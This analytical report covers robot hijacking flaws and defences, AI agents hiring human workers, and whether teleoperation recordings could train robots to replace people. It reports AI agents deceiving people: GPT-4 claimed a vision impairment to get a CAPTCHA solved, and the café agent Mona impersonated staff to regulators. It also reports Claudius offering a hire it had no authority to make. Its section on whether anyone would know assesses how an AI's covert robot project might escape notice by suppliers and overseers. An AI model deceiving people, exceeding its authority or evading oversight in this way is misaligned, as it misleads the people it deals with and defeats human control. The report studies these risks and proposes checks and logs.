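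They measured traffic to the main server at about 1 megabit per second, thousands of times more than the five-minute reports need. The robot may have been sending something else, or the figure may describe a short burst.

Unitree responded faster in 2026. In February, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two ways to take full control of a Go2. In August, Laflamme published a way to take over the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid for research and education, from within Bluetooth range. The attack relied partly on a Unitree cloud service that gave out a robot's secret key without checking who owned it. Unitree had added the missing check in July, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). According to Modern Robotics & A.I., a September update reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, and Laflamme received $6,700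 in rewards. Laflamme tested whether the attack could spread between robots, but only with two machines in one room.

### How one login can reach thousands of robots

Missing ownership checks have exposed much larger fleets. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, used an AI coding assistant to connect a games controller to his new DJI Romo robot vacuum. DJI's servers accepted the credentials for that one vacuum as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 (Lichtenberg 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). DJI fixed the flaw by 11 February and paid a $30,000 reward, according to Glitchwire's *DJI's Romo P robot vacuum is drone tech for your floors*.

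By the end of the summer, Azdoufal had also found a way into the Eiliko, a talking toy robot made by Energize Lab. The company would not answer questions about the flaw, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). The table compares these two cases with two others from 2026.

| Product | Machines within reach | What an intruder could do |
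|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 267 | Track the mowers and send them commands |
| DJI Romo vacuum | Nearly 7,000 in 24 countries | Watch and listen live, and see floor plans |
| Eiliko toy | About 68,000 | Read conversations and change what the toy said |
| Shark vacuums | Up to about 674,000 in one server region | Control the vacuum and, on some models, use its camera |

The Shark figure needs the most caution. A researcher who monitored the region for 24 hours saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, and about 674,000 of them gave a reply linked to the command feature. But the researcher took control of only one other vacuum, also their own. A central relay can expose a whole fleet at once, but it also lets the maker protect every device without the owners' help. SharkNinja, which makes the vacuums, fixed the problem on its servers in July, so owners did not have to install anything.

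Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that a human-supervised AI agent found that the Hookii mowers all used the same login. The agent found 38 flaws in three products, including a window-cleaning robot that accepted new software without checking where it came from. The paper says such work would previously have taken months. But a human team got similar results for one of the products, a powered exoskeleton, in about five hours. Several of the researchers behind the paper work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent, so they have an interest in the comparison.

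The intruders in all these cases were researchers or curious owners, but those who hijacked Ecovacs vacuums were neither. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that strangers took over at least three Deebot X2 vacuums in Minnesota, Texas and California over one week in May 2024. According to techyes' *Hackers took over robovacs to chase pets and yell slurs* (2024), Ecovacs blamed "credential stuffing", or trying passwords stolen from other services. If that is right, the weak point was the owners' accounts.

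Ecovacs vacuums also had a Bluetooth flaw. In October 2024 a researcher working with the Australian broadcaster ABC used it to take over one vacuum and stream live video from it. The OECD's *Robot Vacuum Security Breach Exposes Privacy Risks* (2024) reports that the company had not fixed the flaw despite an earlier warning.

### Attacks on a surgical robot

Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, tested what happens when an attacker interferes with someone doing delicate work, which none of the cases above shows. At the University of Washington, engineering students used Raven II, a surgical robot for research, to move rubber blocks between pegs while another computer on the network interfered with the connection.

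The attacking computer could make the robot follow its commands and ignore the student's. It could also trigger the emergency stop, which halted the robot whenever it received a command to move too fast or too far. A single such command stopped the robot, and repeated ones kept it from restarting.

Merely delaying the data did a lot of damage. Three students whose times the paper lists needed an average of 46 seconds without added delay. When the delay varied unpredictably, mostly by a fraction of a second, they averaged 310 seconds, nearly seven times as long. (The paper's own summary says five times.)

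Altering the students' commands was less effective. Four of the five people who rated this attack seem to have noticed it, and they adjusted within about 1.5 seconds, even when the attacker completely inverted the robot's arms. All five finished the task. Random combinations of changes did more harm, making them drop blocks or trigger the emergency stop. But the students knew an attack might come, so a surgeon who wasn't expecting one might take longer to realise what was wrong.

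### Defences and the effect of delay

Authentication checks who sent a command, and encryption stops outsiders from reading the data or, when combined with authentication, changing it unnoticed. Both need little memory or processing power. When Bonaci and colleagues encrypted the Raven's data, memory use rose by about 3 megabytes and processor use did not noticeably change. Ordinary video calls now encrypt all of their video in real time, although Bonaci and colleagues doubted that a robot could do so quickly enough.

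Some expensive robots still lack encryption and authentication on their command links. The Vision 60 is a robot dog that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-41108* describes a version that had neither protection, so an attacker could impersonate the operator and take full control.

Neither protection stops a dishonest employee or a thief with a valid password. Encryption cannot stop an attacker from holding data back. A robot can reject commands that arrive late, but normal delays vary (jitter), so the time limit has to allow for the slowest normal commands. An attacker can therefore delay faster commands up to that limit without the robot rejecting them.

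A loss-of-link stop, which halts the robot when commands cease, involves the same compromise. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 10 centimetres if the robot waits 0.2 seconds before stopping, and 50 centimetres if it waits one second. The shorter wait is safer, but it would make the robot stop repeatedly on an unsteady intercontinental link. An attacker who blocks the signal can also force a stop, which is dangerous for a car in traffic.

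Local safety limits do not depend on the link, because the robot caps its own speed, force and reach whatever the command. An intruder could still do damage within those limits, for instance by closing the wrong valve. Someone with full control of the robot's computer might remove limits that exist only in software, so the most important ones should be built into separate hardware. The Raven experiments also suggest that the robot should ignore a forbidden command and raise an alarm rather than halt, because halting would give an attacker more power.

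A physical stop button that cuts power to the motors works even if an attacker controls the software, but someone has to be close enough to press it. Under the delay budget given earlier, an operator in Manila would need about 0.4 seconds to see an arm in Tokyo move wrongly and stop it, assuming the command gets through. *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in the Vision 60 robot that let an attacker on the local network disconnect the real operator.

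Logs can reveal an intruder who avoids causing a disturbance. Comparing the robot's log with the operator's office's log will show any commands the robot carried out that the office never sent. This requires a copy of the robot's log stored elsewhere, because an intruder with full control could alter the one on the robot. Another Vision 60 flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12990* (2026), let a second person join a live session unnoticed, watch the video and partly control the robot dog. A log of every connection might reveal that intruder. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* listed no fix for either flaw.

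### What an intruder could get done

Gaining access to a robot is much easier than getting hours of skilled work from it. Researchers needed only a few minutes of control to prove most of these flaws, often on their own machines. Mayoral-Vilches cites a survey that found no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid. The Ecovacs hijackers controlled other people's machines but soon revealed themselves. Daniel Swenson, an owner in Minnesota, heard a voice from his vacuum and then saw in the app that a stranger was using its camera and remote control, according to Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024). These hijackers wanted attention, and quieter intruders may never have been discovered.

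Spying is the easiest use of a hijacked robot to hide, because the robot does not have to move. Physical work is much harder to hide. Most of the exposed machines are vacuums, mowers and toys, and an attacker who controlled 674,000 vacuums still could not tighten a bolt. A humanoid could, but only if it was already beside the right bolt with the right tool and a charged battery. At the speed experienced operators reached on household chores, a job that takes ten minutes by hand could require more than an hour of undetected control. If the work used up parts or moved heavy objects, the owner would see the results afterwards.

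An idle robot arm in an empty building at night would be a better target. An intruder using an operator's stolen account would have working video and controls from the start. The robot company could still notice the extra session, and the arm could use only the materials within its reach. AI tools make flaws quicker to find, as in the case of Azdoufal's vacuum, but an intruder would still need to find a capable robot in a suitable place. Anyone who needed many hours of work would probably do better to rent a robot and hire operators openly.

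## Whether an AI could hire remote operators to do physical work

AI agents have hired people to assemble gym equipment, make coffee and staff a shop, but no published case shows one hiring someone to operate a robot remotely. Human organisers funded those agents and took legal responsibility for them. An agent that also had to obtain a robot would need more help.

### AI agents that have engaged people

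The best-known early example comes from OpenAI's safety tests of its language model GPT-4, published in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was checking whether the model could acquire resources by itself. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and carried out the model's instructions there. GPT-4 wrote to a worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The test showed that a model could deceive a worker in writing, but not that it could find and pay one unaided.

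Later agents did much more of the hiring themselves. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses, gave an agent called Bengt a computer, a phone and a camera, and asked it to get a gym assembled. The company's post *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, apparently from early 2026, says that a worker arrived by the end of the week. Bengt gave him instructions by phone, watched through the camera and paid him ten times the minimum wage. It did not tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching. The worker had guessed from its voice that it was an AI, and had no complaints.

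Andon Labs then signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. According to the launch post, which blooloop quotes, Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. In Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that its tools include a bank account and a phone system, and that it consults a human "Board" when it is stuck.

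Managing people was harder for Luna than hiring them. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and reconsider whether the worker was suitable. Luna then recommended firing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

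A third Andon Labs agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Euronews (2026) reports that Mona obtained the permits, found suppliers and hired the baristas. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode.

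Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claudius, the AI agent that ran its office shop, less freedom. *Project Vend* (2025) says that Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to approve each purchase. People also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered a member of staff a security job at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the offer was below California's minimum wage.

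These accounts come mostly from the companies that ran the trials, which benefit from the publicity but have also reported embarrassing failures. They show that an agent can recruit people for ordinary work, but give much less reason to think it could keep paying for that work indefinitely. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular human help. Luna's shop had not made one by August 2026. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reported in May that the café had sold more than $5,700 of goods since mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and agents using the stronger models released since then may do better.

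### How much work AI agents buy

RentAHuman, a website that opened on 1 February 2026, lets AI agents hire people through a programming interface and holds payments until the work is done. Its homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but there are far fewer jobs.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public listings on 20 February. Some were for hundreds of workers each, mainly for social-media tasks, so the listings offered 12,049 places in total. Only about 295 places, or 2.4%, were filled. (The paper also describes 295 as a number of listings, but its breakdown matches a count of places.) Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no worker recorded. Median pay was $25, and a typical listing had 29 applications.

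Of the 303 listings, 99 came through software connections. People can use these connections too, so this doesn't prove that AI agents wrote those listings. The count would also miss any listings that agents posted through an ordinary browser.

By 31 May the site had more listings, but most were no longer active. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that 531 had been cancelled. Removing advertisements and other entries that were not real tasks left 779. Of these, 72 were labelled as having an agent or bot as the customer, under only 20 different names. Rival sites were nearly empty. In August one had no open listings and another had four.

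Neither study could measure how many people did the work and were paid. A researcher on the February study followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who also earned nothing.

There are therefore too few customers for the available workers. About half of the May tasks required someone to act in the physical world, compared with 75% of those with an agent or bot label. Few customers posted the labelled tasks, so the difference may not hold in general. RentAHuman says, in a statement published by its start-up investor Y Combinator, that it also collects data for robotics firms and supplies workers to an AI-managed laundromat.

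### What a robot job would require

Hiring through a robot adds several requirements to those that Bengt and Luna met.

| Requirement | What exists | What AI agents have done | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Accounts and cards in a company's name | Spent a budget and paid workers | Dependable income |
| Legal identity | People and companies that can sign contracts | Acted for a company | Legal standing of their own |
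| Robot at a useful site | Robots installed for one customer's work; some short-term rental | No known case | A service that puts a robot wherever a customer asks |
| Operators | Staffing firms and pools of freelancers | Hired shop and café staff | Evidence that an agent can train and manage operators |
| Instructions | Phone, text and video | Directed the assembly of a gym | Reliable knowledge of what the site and equipment allow |
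| Checking | Photos, video and robot recordings | Watched work by camera | Proof that is hard to fake, and consistent follow-up |
| Repair and delivery | Couriers and technicians | Ordered goods and engaged tradespeople | Someone close to the robot when it fails |

An agent cannot sign a robot lease for itself, because it is not a legal person. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) argues that when an agent posts a job and someone accepts, the contract must belong to the agent's developer, the owner of the account or the platform. The law has not settled which. But an agent with a company's card and permission to use it can already buy a great deal, and the owner of the account may not know what each purchase is for.

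The largest gap is access to a robot. A customer can hire operators through Aktoria but must already have a robot. Telexistence supplies robots, but for stocking shop shelves. An AI agent would have to put together a robot, a site, a network connection and a team of operators from separate suppliers, which is harder than anything demonstrated in these trials.

The agent's instructions could also go wrong more often than they did in the café, where local knowledge corrected several of its mistakes. The baristas knew, for example, that the kitchen had no stove. An operator abroad would lack such knowledge and see only what the cameras show, so they might not know that a part is the wrong size or that a shelf cannot bear the load.

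Using a robot makes the work easier to check. On RentAHuman, 37% of the tasks in May asked for a photo as proof and 27% for a video. A robot can record data from its cameras, joints and motors throughout the job. But the recording may not show whether a bolt is tight, and someone has to act on what it does show. Luna's employee was late often enough for the pattern to be obvious.

An AI that hired remote operators would still need someone on site to repair robots that break down, and that person could often have done the original job.

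### How many robots an outsider could use

No organisation publishes a count of robots that have usable hands and are open to outside operators. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts more than four million industrial robots in the world's factories. Most repeat one programmed job in a fixed place, often with a welding gun or a suction cup instead of a hand, and their owners have no reason to lend them to strangers.

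Humanoids are more adaptable but much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. Many went to laboratories, exhibitions and training centres. Chinese firms rent humanoids by the day, mainly for events and usually with a technician. Telexistence's 300 or so robot arms in shops already work with remote operators, but only operators the company has arranged.

The number that an unknown customer could book for useful manual work is therefore probably in the hundreds, and is unlikely to exceed a few thousand. A deliberately generous figure of 10,000 shows how little difference this makes. If all of them ran day and night at 0.13 times human speed, which is what experienced operators managed on household chores, they would do as much as

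10,000 × 0.13 × (168 ÷ 40) ≈ 5,500 full-time workers.

The 168 is the number of hours in a week, and the 40 is the number a worker works. Perhaps two billion people do mainly manual work. The supply of robots may grow quickly, but even if it doubled every year from 10,000, it would take ten years to reach about ten million, or one for every 200 manual workers. Robots that worked faster would narrow the gap sooner.

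### Why not hire a person on the spot?

For most jobs, a person at the site is the better choice. The table uses the earlier cost estimates, which assume one operator per robot and 2,000 hours of use a year.

| | Person on the spot | Robot with a remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an hour's worth of work | About $7.50 at Japan's minimum wage | About $49 with an operator in Manila |
| Speed | Normal | About an eighth of normal on household chores |
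| Skill | Whoever is available locally, with full use of touch | Anyone with a good connection, usually with little or no touch |
| Others who learn of the job | Site owner, payment company and perhaps a marketplace | Site owner, payment company, robot owner, staffing firm and technician |
| Data | Video, if the worker wears a camera | Video, joint positions and the operator's commands |

Luna's $100,000 would buy about 13,000 hours of work at Japan's minimum wage, or more than six years of one person's full-time labour. The same money spent on robots with operators in Manila would buy the equivalent of about 2,000 hours of that work, or one year. Neither figure includes the cost of recruitment, and the second also excludes the cost of delivering the robot. A job that takes a person two hours would take the robot more than 15 hours, so the job would probably need at least two operators, one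 after the other.

The robot does not offer much secrecy either, because using it involves more companies, each with its own contracts and records. An agent that wanted to involve few people would therefore have little reason to choose the robot, although a worker on site sees more of the surroundings and may understand better what the job is for.

There are exceptions, such as dangerous sites, tasks that need a distant specialist, and robots that rarely need their operator.

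An AI might also hire a remote operator instead of a local worker to collect data for training a robot to work without people. Video of a local worker is cheaper, but it lacks the robot's movements and the operator's commands. The AI might pay extra for recordings with that data, even if a local worker could do the immediate job better. Until the robot learned to work alone, the AI would depend on an operator who could refuse or resign, just as a local worker could.

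### Whether anyone would know

One argument that such a project could go unnoticed is that the operators would know little about it. Someone in Manila who uses a robot to fit brackets in another country can see the brackets but not what the project is for. The operator may not recognise the customer's name, and staffing firms do not always reveal it. The delivery-robot employer in Davao, for example, does not name its client to applicants.

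Workers on online marketplaces may not know whether a person or a program is hiring them. In February, all 99 RentAHuman listings that came through software connections were labelled "human", and Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that workers had no reliable way to tell the difference. Officials can be misled too. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the Stockholm café's AI agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

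However, other parties also see parts of the work. The staffing firm knows the operators' hours and instructions, and the robot company can see where its machine is and what it is doing. The site owner sees deliveries and visitors, the bank sees who pays whom, and regulators may see permits, imports and accident reports. Any of them could ask questions that an operator would not think to ask.

This gives less protection against small projects than large ones. One afternoon's work would hardly stand out. But directly controlled robots work so slowly that doing the work of 100 people in the same hours would take about 770 robots, with as many operators on duty. That is more than twice the number of robots in Telexistence's fleet and almost 13 times the number of staff in the Manila office. So few robots are available to rent that it would be hard to get that many without suppliers noticing.

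A medium-sized project is harder to judge, because each party might see only ordinary work and nobody might be responsible for considering the whole project. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) identifies this as an unsolved problem for marketplaces where agents hire people, and says the marketplaces' filters need to assess combinations of steps that look harmless separately. Suppliers also have a reason not to ask too many questions, because they earn money from the work.

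Even if a supplier recognised that a customer was an AI, it would not know whether the AI was misaligned. Luna, an AI, bought books and candles, and there was nothing wrong with those purchases. It would be more useful for the supplier to ask who authorised the agent to do this particular job.

### Customer checks and logs

Banks in most countries must identify their customers and find out who owns or controls a company that opens an account. These checks would make it hard for an AI to open an account without a human's involvement. They would be much less effective against an agent that misused an account its owner had lawfully given it, because the bank would find a real company whose directors might not know what the agent was buying.

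No law specific to remote robot work seems to require similar checks. One possible model is the US Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train certain powerful AI models. Robot rental firms and operator marketplaces could confirm who the legal customer is, ask whether an AI agent is placing the order, and contact a named person before large or unusual jobs. These checks would cost little for a firm with a few corporate clients, but more for a website that sells $25 tasks.

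RentAHuman currently demands more proof from workers than from customers. In YeckehZaare's sample, 31% of tasks included a request for proof of the worker's identity. The customer's label came from the customer or the platform and did not establish who was in control. Customer checks could reduce the risk to workers who have to identify themselves to an unknown employer.

Marketplaces can also screen the jobs themselves. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to find listings that asked for things like fake accounts or impersonation. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. The site had no comparable screening at the time. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so the rules would probably work less well on new ones. They also apply to one listing at a time, so they would miss a harmful project split into innocent-looking jobs.

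Logs would help investigators connect those jobs. For each job, the robot company and the staffing firm could record the customer, the person or agent who gave the instructions, who approved the payment and what the robot did. If the two firms kept separate records, neither could secretly change the history on its own. But storing the records for longer would mean keeping more video of operators at work and of the people around the robot.

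The organisation running the agent can intervene earlier than any supplier. Anthropic required a person to approve Claudius's purchases, and Andon Labs employs Luna's staff itself so that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Either company could stop a robot rental before it began, provided someone read the request and understood its purpose.

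## Whether hired operators could train the robots that replace them

An AI system that paid operators to move robots would get the finished work and also a recording of a person doing it. If the recordings taught robots to do the same work, the AI could in principle pay people until it no longer needed them. The argument has five steps:

1. Operators do useful physical work through robots.
2. The work produces recordings that robots can learn from.
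3. Training on the recordings makes the robots more autonomous.
4. Operators who are no longer needed for those tasks move to new ones and record those too.
5. The cycle repeats until no task needs a person.

| Step | Findings that support it | Findings that weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work | Operators in Manila help keep about 300 shop robots working | Direct control at the speed measured on household chores costs over six times Japan's minimum wage |
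| Recordings | Telexistence supplies its teleoperation records to Physical Intelligence for training | Recordings capture little touch, and delay makes them worse |
| More autonomy | Some robots reached 100% success at one job after a few hours of corrected practice | No commercial fleet has published figures that show a falling human share |
| New tasks | GR00T 2 learned most new tasks from five demonstrations each | A suitable robot has to be at each new site |
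| No people | None | Rare failures, new products and breakdowns keep creating work for people |

Companies have already trained robots on operators' work in narrow jobs. It is doubtful whether repeating this process would eventually replace operators entirely, because success at one job after another does not show that the jobs will run out.

### What a million hours would cost

Suppose 1,000 operators in Manila each work 2,000 hours a year at $1.70 an hour, and half of that time produces usable recordings. Half is slightly more than the share Chinese collectors achieve, which is three or four usable hours from an eight-hour shift.

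usable hours = 1,000 × 2,000 × 0.5 = 1 million

wages = 1,000 × 2,000 × $1.70 = $3.4 million

The operators also need robots. The table uses the earlier assumptions of $20,000 for a robot that lasts three years, $2,000 a year for upkeep and $600 for the link. It adds $3,000 a year in rent for each robot's space, and the wages of one helper for every ten robots in use. The helper earns Japan's minimum wage, puts objects back and frees stuck machines.

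| Yearly cost | One shift, 1,000 robots | Three shifts, 333 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' wages | $3.4 million | $3.4 million |
| Robots | $6.7 million | $2.2 million |
| Upkeep and link | $2.6 million | $0.9 million |
| Space | $3.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Helpers on site | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| **Total** | **$17.2 million** | **$9.0 million** |
| **Per usable hour** | **$17** | **$9** |

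With one shift, the robots cost about twice as much as the people who operate them, and doubling the operators' pay would raise the total by only a fifth. Running three shifts nearly halves the total and makes wages the largest item, although robots that work around the clock may not last three years.

These totals are probably too low. In China, an hour of usable data from a real robot sells for $75 to $150. Higher wages and the sellers' profit explain part of the gap, but the table also leaves out managers, software and the work of checking the recordings. One expert estimated that preparing an hour of footage costs 500 to 700 yuan, which would add $75 to $105 million for a million hours. Teleoperation should need less preparation than video, because the robot records its own joint positions. Even at $10 an hour, checking the recordings would cost more than the robots.

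The useful work would pay for little of this. At about a dollar's worth of labour an hour, two million hours of direct control would produce roughly $2 million of work, so the recordings would have to justify the rest of the cost. A fleet like Telexistence's earns money from its work but records few interventions. If 300 robots need 12,000 rescues a day in total and each takes 30 seconds, the fleet would record 100 hours of rescues a day and take 27 years to reach a million hours.

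An AI would also need robots. An unknown customer probably couldn't rent 1,000 suitable ones, but a company with money could buy them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that makers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Today's agents would have more trouble getting the money. Andon Labs gave its agent Luna $100,000 to run a shop, which would cover fewer than 6,000 usable hours.

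### What the largest datasets have achieved

No published model has been trained on close to a million hours of teleoperation. GR00T 2 used 23,500 hours. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, reports that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 used more than 7,200 hours of Xiaomi's own robot recordings, though it trained mainly on over 100,000 hours from hand-held grippers. Such totals are not directly comparable, according to the survey, because developers filter and process their data differently. The datasets that approach a million hours are recordings of people's own hands.

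| Model | Hours recorded from people | Robot data | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-2 | Over 1 million | Added after the main training | Average score of 53% on 14 tasks |
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 | About 1 hour per task | 99% success on several simple tasks |
| GR00T 2 | About 413,000 | 23,500 hours, plus five demonstrations per new task | 95% success on 50 new tasks |

Dyna Robotics (2026) trained DYNA-2 on first-person video. According to Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the average score rose from 20% with 1,000 hours of video to 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. One task, turning the key of a lockbox, stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% with a million. More data can therefore produce a skill that the model previously lacked, but even with a million hours, the average was still far below what unattended work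 requires.

Generalist's *GEN-1* (2026) reports stronger results, with an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for the company's previous model and 19% for a model without the general training. One robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. Generalist chose simple tasks, and says that other tasks did not reach 99% and that some jobs need even higher reliability.

GEN-1's main training used data from low-cost devices that people wore while they worked, and no robot data. Generalist argues that teleoperation produces slower and less fluid recordings because operators lack force feedback, see poorly and work with a delay. The company has an interest in promoting its own method, but operators' slow speeds on household chores support its argument. An AI that wanted training data would do better to pay most of its workers to wear such devices, and to hire operators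 only for the last hour or so of robot data per task.

### Changing the assumptions

At the earlier estimate of 67 hours of demonstrations per skill, a million hours would cover about 15,000 skills. At GEN-1's rate of one hour per task, they would cover a million tasks, and operators' wages would hardly matter. But GEN-1 could learn that quickly only because it had already trained on half a million hours of other data, and the cost of that general training remains.

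The data's usefulness also depends on how well it transfers between robot bodies. Dyna Robotics says that DYNA-2 works on fixed arms, prototype humanoids and robotic hands after hours of local training. If nothing transferred and the operators used ten kinds of robot, each kind would have 100,000 hours of data. Going by DYNA-2's results, the average would fall only from 53% to 45%, but the robots would no longer be able to turn the key. This is a rough guide, since those results come from video rather than teleoperation.

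Simulation would remove the need for robots, space and helpers. Employing 1,000 operators would cost about $3.9 million a year, nearly all of it wages, based on the computing cost estimated by the developers of COBALT, the phone-based platform. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes a simulator that learned from 44,000 hours of human video and predicts about 11 camera frames a second, which its developers consider fast enough for live teleoperation. But operators working in simulation would do no useful work, and simulated friction and contact are still less reliable than the real thing.

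Software can also multiply existing recordings. For Qwen-RobotManip, it turned 1,933 hours of first-person video into 24,808 hours of movements that a robot could make. The added hours are probably worth less than newly recorded ones, because they come from videos of the same people doing the same things. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found that variety improves robots' performance independently of the number of hours.

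The AI might do the planning itself and need people only for physical contact. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes a similar division, with language models increasingly choosing what a robot should do and training on teleoperation recordings teaching it how to move. If contact takes up a fifth of each task and operators switch between robots without waiting, 200 operators could record all the contact in the model above, which would cut the wage bill by $2.7 million. The total cost would fall by only about a sixth, because the robots would still have to carry out the whole task.

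### Whether the recordings can teach touch

That division of labour relies on people for what the recordings capture worst. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that present humanoids will not become dexterous even if investors spend billions of dollars on training them. Part of his argument is that a human hand detects pressure and slipping in great detail, but today's equipment does not record most of those signals. More hours of the same recordings would therefore not supply them.

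Brooks still holds this view. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that he called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". He does expect plenty of humanoids within 15 years, but he thinks they will look like neither today's robots nor people.

Binder replies that a robot may not need a human sense of touch. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no feeling. A factory built for robots could also fix tools to their arms, so they would not have to grip a handle. Another reply is that robots could combine different sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for the limits of cameras.

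People controlling robots remotely did chores at about an eighth of normal speed, which suggests that the robots' bodies hold them back and that better software alone would not be enough. But much of that slowness comes from working through cameras and awkward controls, which software running on the robot can avoid. GEN-1 can work faster than its demonstrations, and folds a box in about 12 seconds. Brooks's objection therefore looks weak for packing and folding, but remains strong for jobs such as sewing, where people rely on touch.

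### People first, then robots

Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* describes a transition that begins with workers on site rather than remote operators. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026) divides it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots take over and build more robots, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar argue that the first phase could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. One critic, David Manheim, thinks this may be an underestimate because they assumed that workers' ability follows a bell curve. If the best workers are many times better than average, AI instructions that brought others closer to that level would raise output by more.

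Their order fits the costs better than the operator cycle does. One of Andon Labs' agents has already had a worker assemble a gym by giving instructions over the phone, and a local worker costs less than a sixth as much as a robot controlled from Manila. If the worker wears a camera, the job also produces the kind of video used to train DYNA-2.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, imagines a misaligned superintelligence instructing factory builders through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses in 2028. By the end of that year, the factories make a million robots a month, and the robot economy could double in about a year by itself.

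Denain and Rivière give reasons to expect slower growth. Humanoids need high-precision reducers, gears that trade a motor's speed for force, and current world supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think makers could reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, or perhaps 5 to 10 million if things went well. *AI 2027* puts production at 12 million robots of various kinds a year, two years earlier. Unlike *AI 2027*, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots.

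The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, but robots still transform the economy. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, describes output roughly doubling every year and robots building whole apartment blocks.

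Many economists expect much less. In Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, one speaker expects economists to find a forecast of 10% annual growth by 2035 absurdly high and AI forecasters to find it absurdly low. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weigh nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, to the idea that growth could become about ten times as fast as today's. They find such growth plausible but do not think the evidence justifies high confidence.

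Binder answers the bottleneck objection with US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. Without new technology, a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers, because the people who had done the other 19 could move to it.

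This assumes that the freed workers can reach the remaining tasks. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, someone has to be at that mine. Remote operators could ease this, since one person could help at a mine in the morning and a factory in the afternoon. But each site would need a working robot, and difficult remote jobs have so far relied on people nearby to deal with faults.

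Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers have studied how capable AI may become much more closely than how hard particular technologies would be to build. It names one public exception, in which Binder designed a simple solar power system that robots could build and estimated that it could double in size within weeks. The shortage of such studies is a reason to distrust precise dates on either side.

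### Doing the work without people

A robot that can stack any shelf still depends on people who make its motors, generate its electricity and replace its worn parts. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) reports that FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has had robots assembling other robots in an unlit factory since 2001. After a quarter of a century, the company still needs human suppliers and engineers.

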